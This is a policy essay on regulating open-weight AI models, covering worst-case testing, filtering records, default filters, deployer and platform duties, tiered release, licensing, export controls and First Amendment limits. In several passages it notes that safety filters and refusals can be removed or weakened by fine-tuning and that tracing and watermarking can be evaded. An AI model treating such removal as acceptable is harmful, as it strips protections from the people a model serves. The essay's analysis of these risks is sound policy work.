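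The case for restriction starts from the fact that publication is irreversible and safeguards are easy to remove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in a statement published by the company that access may help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

Amodei also says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released.

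Neither side, then, publicly supports a general ban, but a mandatory test could amount to one, depending on what it required. If a model's safeguards had to survive deliberate modification, probably no current open model would pass. If the test instead measured how dangerous a model was without its safeguards, most open models could pass.

### Knowledge and control

California faced a similar problem when it regulated operating systems. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to give apps an age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

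After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the bill. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the revised bill covers finished consumer products and exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. He concludes more generally that duties should match what each party knows and controls.

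A model's developer chooses the training data, the tests and the release date, but doesn't know what people do with their copies. The principle therefore supports a duty to test and document the model, but not to monitor everyone who downloads it. dri.es compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars have separate responsibilities.

Copying California's exemption directly would go too far, because the exemption depends on the licence. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence but still controlled how it trained the model. A rule based only on what developers know would also reward those that never test their models. A regulator could avoid this by requiring every developer to run a basic test and adding further duties if the results are worrying.

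The table compares the main options.

| Requirement | Who must act | What a regulator could check | Does it outlast the download? | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Developer or outside tester | Methods, effort and results | The findings remain useful until better training methods appear | Low for a first screening, high for a full test |
| Data-filtering records | Developer that did the pretraining | Filter rules, amounts removed, samples and test scores | Missing knowledge can stay missing for a while | Low for the records, but a team can't filter someone else's finished model |
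| Filter on by default | Developer, then each operator | Whether the standard package runs the filter, and how well | Only while the operator keeps it on | Low, because free filters exist |
| Declared values and tests | Developer, then anyone who retrains the model | The target, questions and answers | The results apply only to the version tested | Low to moderate |
| Hosting-platform duties | Platform | Labels, file checks and removal times | On that platform, but not in existing copies | Very low |
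| Commercial-deployer duties | Company that runs the model for others | The live service, its settings and its logs | Yes, for that company's users | None, unless the developer also runs a service |
| Tracing of derived models | Developers and platforms | The stated base model and similarities between files | Mostly for people who cooperate | Low |
| Staged release | Developer | Who had access and what they found | No, it ends when the weights become public | Moderate |
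| Government licensing | Developer and licensing agency | The application and test evidence | It can prevent a release but not undo one | High |
| Liability | Whoever is legally responsible for the harm | Evidence in court | Yes, if the victim can identify and sue someone | Hard to predict |

### What developers can do before release

Worst-case testing suits open-weight models best, because the tester assumes that users will remove the safeguards. The regulator would need to know how much time, money and expertise the tester used. It could also ask for access to the modified model and repeat part of the test.

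The regulator also has to decide what result would justify stopping a release. dri.es proposes two conditions, that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. These conditions protect developers from speculative objections. But the first can hide a gradual increase in danger, because each model is compared with the tools that already exist. Under the second, every government could decide that blocking a model is pointless because another country would release a similar one. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities, agreed between countries, would solve both problems, but no such agreement exists.

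Requiring full tests for every small model would be too expensive. Amodei welcomes proposals that exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Size alone would be a poor way to decide which models are exempt. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, notes that people make child abuse images with models well below 10 billion parameters. The threshold needs to depend on the type of model and the harm. Public test institutes could do the full tests for developers that can't afford them.

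Records of data filtering would show a regulator what the developer tried to remove. They should include the filter's rules and error rates, the share of data removed, and samples for an inspector to check confidentially. They should also include test results, because filtering can have little effect, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. A regulator could use these records to check a claim like Moonshot's about removing hacking data, although records alone can't make a model safer.

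A more modest measure would require developers to include a filter in the standard package, switched on by default. The regulator could check this by installing the package and sending it test requests. Operators can still remove the filter, but Tech Policy Press argues that this is no reason to leave safety features out. That argument holds for accidental harm, because many operators never change default settings, but a regulator shouldn't count the filter as protection against a determined attacker.

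Developers could also state which values a model should express and publish tests against that statement. For example, a developer might promise that its model treats lawful political requests the same way for every country. A tester could check this by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the place name, as Liu and colleagues did. A company that retrains the model would have to run the tests again. The results would help customers choose a model, and the government would not have to decide which political answers are correct, unlike under China's standard.

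### What platforms and service providers can do afterwards

Duties on commercial deployers are the most reliable option after release, because a deployer controls a running copy. It can install a filter, limit the model's access to tools, keep logs and close accounts. A regulator can test the service as an ordinary customer would, without the original developer's help. These duties work best for models too large to run at home.

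Hosting platforms control less, but they can check files for malicious code, display test results and remove models after a credible report. From January 2027, California's AB 853, as passed in 2025, will forbid sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly offering a generative system that doesn't put provenance marks in its output. These marks identify images, video and audio as AI-made. The word "knowingly" means that a platform doesn't have to investigate every upload, but it can't ignore clear evidence. The law may have little effect on modified copies, since common changes to a model can make its marks undetectable.

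Platforms could also help trace derived models by requiring each uploader to name the base model and version. If a researcher then found that a kind of fine-tuning weakened the base model's refusals, the platform could warn everyone who had named that model. Platforms can check some declarations by comparing the models' weights, because fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. This check doesn't work for distillation, which trains a separate student model with its own weights. *Beyond the Binary* says people can still get around current tracing and watermarking methods, but expects better ones to make safer releases possible. For now, tracing is more useful for sending safety notices than for catching criminals.

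### Between open and closed

*Beyond the Binary* recommends releasing models in tiers. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting the weights.

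Tiered release keeps some of the benefits of openness and gives the developer time to find problems. But a single leak would make the weights public permanently, and the law may be little help afterwards. Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. Tiers also need an agreed danger threshold and someone to enforce it, because otherwise a developer can put its own model in the least restrictive tier.

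A safe harbour offers developers legal protection if they meet set standards. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes one for the leading American laboratories. It would protect them from antitrust law when they work together to improve security and prevent the copying of their models. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

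That could increase the supply of tested open models, but it wouldn't help most small developers, who have little reason to worry about antitrust law. A safe harbour from liability would help them more. A developer that ran the required tests and reported the results honestly would not be liable for changes that others later made to the model, but it would remain liable for false reports. The standards would need regular updates, or companies could keep their protection by running outdated tests.

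Liability without a safe harbour gives developers and deployers a reason to take care, and it doesn't require a regulator to predict every kind of harm. But a victim may not know which model caused the harm, and the person responsible may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Holding the original developer liable for every modified copy would mainly discourage small teams from publishing, because they couldn't prevent the harm or afford the claims.

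Government licensing lets regulators act before a model causes harm. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare it with the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, where companies must first provide evidence of safety. The comparison is attractive because an open release can't be reversed. Mark and Scher also warn that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so several new versions could appear during a six-month approval process. Licensing makes most sense for the few models whose tests show a serious danger.

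### What export controls can reach

A national law may have no effect on a developer or hosting company in another country. It has more force against a closed model from a domestic developer. The June order against Anthropic required a licence to export two models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time.

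Even that order had an uncertain legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as "releasing" its technology under the export rules. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Lawfare describes as the market's response to it.

American export law has barely applied to open models. Cremean (2025) notes in *AI Export Controls* that existing controls on AI software cover only niche, closed-weight systems, and considers it impossible to control open-source models that anyone can use. A January 2025 rule would have covered the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open ones, and the government moved to rescind it that May. Controlling open releases would require developers to check who downloads their models. According to an article in Just Security, such checks would destroy open access and do little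 about misuse within the United States.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One candidate is computing power, because large models need advanced chips for training and for serving many users. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to such chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule could slow the training of future models, but it can't stop someone from running a small model they already have.

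Governments can also restrict which models they buy. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation and was relying partly on procurement bans. Such bans can protect government systems, but they don't prevent misuse elsewhere.

Mandatory testing would have similar gaps if only one country required it. Amodei says effective testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Until then, a country can regulate the services sold to its own residents, including those that run foreign models. That protects users of those services but not victims of an attacker abroad.

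### Free-speech limits

In the United States, developers could challenge some of these requirements under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power over speech. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the amendment protects model weights.

An older case concerned Snuffle, an encryption program whose creator objected to needing a government licence to publish it. Courts gave some protection to its source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another. An appeal court declined to protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and Mark and Scher think weights are closer to that. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) takes a similar view. But another article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of "pure speech" and deserve the strongest protection.

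*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whichever view the courts adopt. Mark and Scher list four protections that apply when the government licenses speech: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. An agency that could delay an open release indefinitely and without giving reasons would be vulnerable in court.

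The government must show that a rule targeting particular ideas or subjects is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while a content-neutral rule needs only a substantial relation to an important interest. Mark and Scher think restrictions on help with biological weapons could meet the stricter standard. A law requiring certain answers about a political event would be much less likely to meet it.

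Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, goes further, arguing that a company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails are protected editorial decisions. If courts agreed, even a required default filter could be hard to defend. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional but rejects the idea that all safety laws are suspect.

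Requiring developers to declare their values is therefore legally safer than telling them which values to choose. But *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that compulsory disclosure may also violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. Requiring a company to disclose a fact, such as which base model it used, is probably easier to defend than requiring it to state its position on a political controversy.

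### A five-person team with a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose five people fine-tune a company's open 7-billion-parameter chat model for general use. They plan to publish the new weights on Hugging Face for free. They have no lawyer or security specialist, and they don't run a chatbot.

Developers who build on someone else's model could easily name the base model and version, describe their own training data and link to the original developer's filtering record. They would have to say so if the original developer hadn't published one. They couldn't filter the pretraining data themselves, but a team that trained its own model from scratch could do so cheaply, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

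Checking refusals would take more work. The team could put 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests to the model before and after fine-tuning. Reading the 1,200 answers at one minute each would take 20 hours, or 40 if the team tested two languages. If refusals had weakened, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen safety examples might restore them. As with the filter tests, a perfect score on 300 requests wouldn't rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

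The developer could also supply a filter, though this could make the model harder to run. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, and Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, needs another 6. Together they wouldn't fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card without compression. A rule that allowed a smaller filter would make more sense here than one that specified a particular product.

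To declare the model's values, the team could publish a page on how the model should handle political and personal questions, and perhaps 100 matched pairs of test prompts. It could also give a few outside testers access for two weeks before release. A small team could do all of this, but it would need a clear template and free test questions to avoid spending weeks designing its own.

The team would not be able to run a full worst-case test in biology and cybersecurity. A first screening could compare the model with others of similar ability that specialists have already tested. If the model did no better than those on dangerous tasks, and the team hadn't added specialised biology or hacking data, the regulator could reasonably require no further testing. If the screening found something unusual, a public institute could do the full test before release.

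The team couldn't monitor every user, recall the weights or promise that refusals would survive modification. A regulator that demanded any of these would in effect forbid the release. If the team later opened its own public chatbot, it would control the server, so regulators could reasonably require it, as the deployer, to keep a filter on, respond to reports and block accounts that repeatedly misuse the service.
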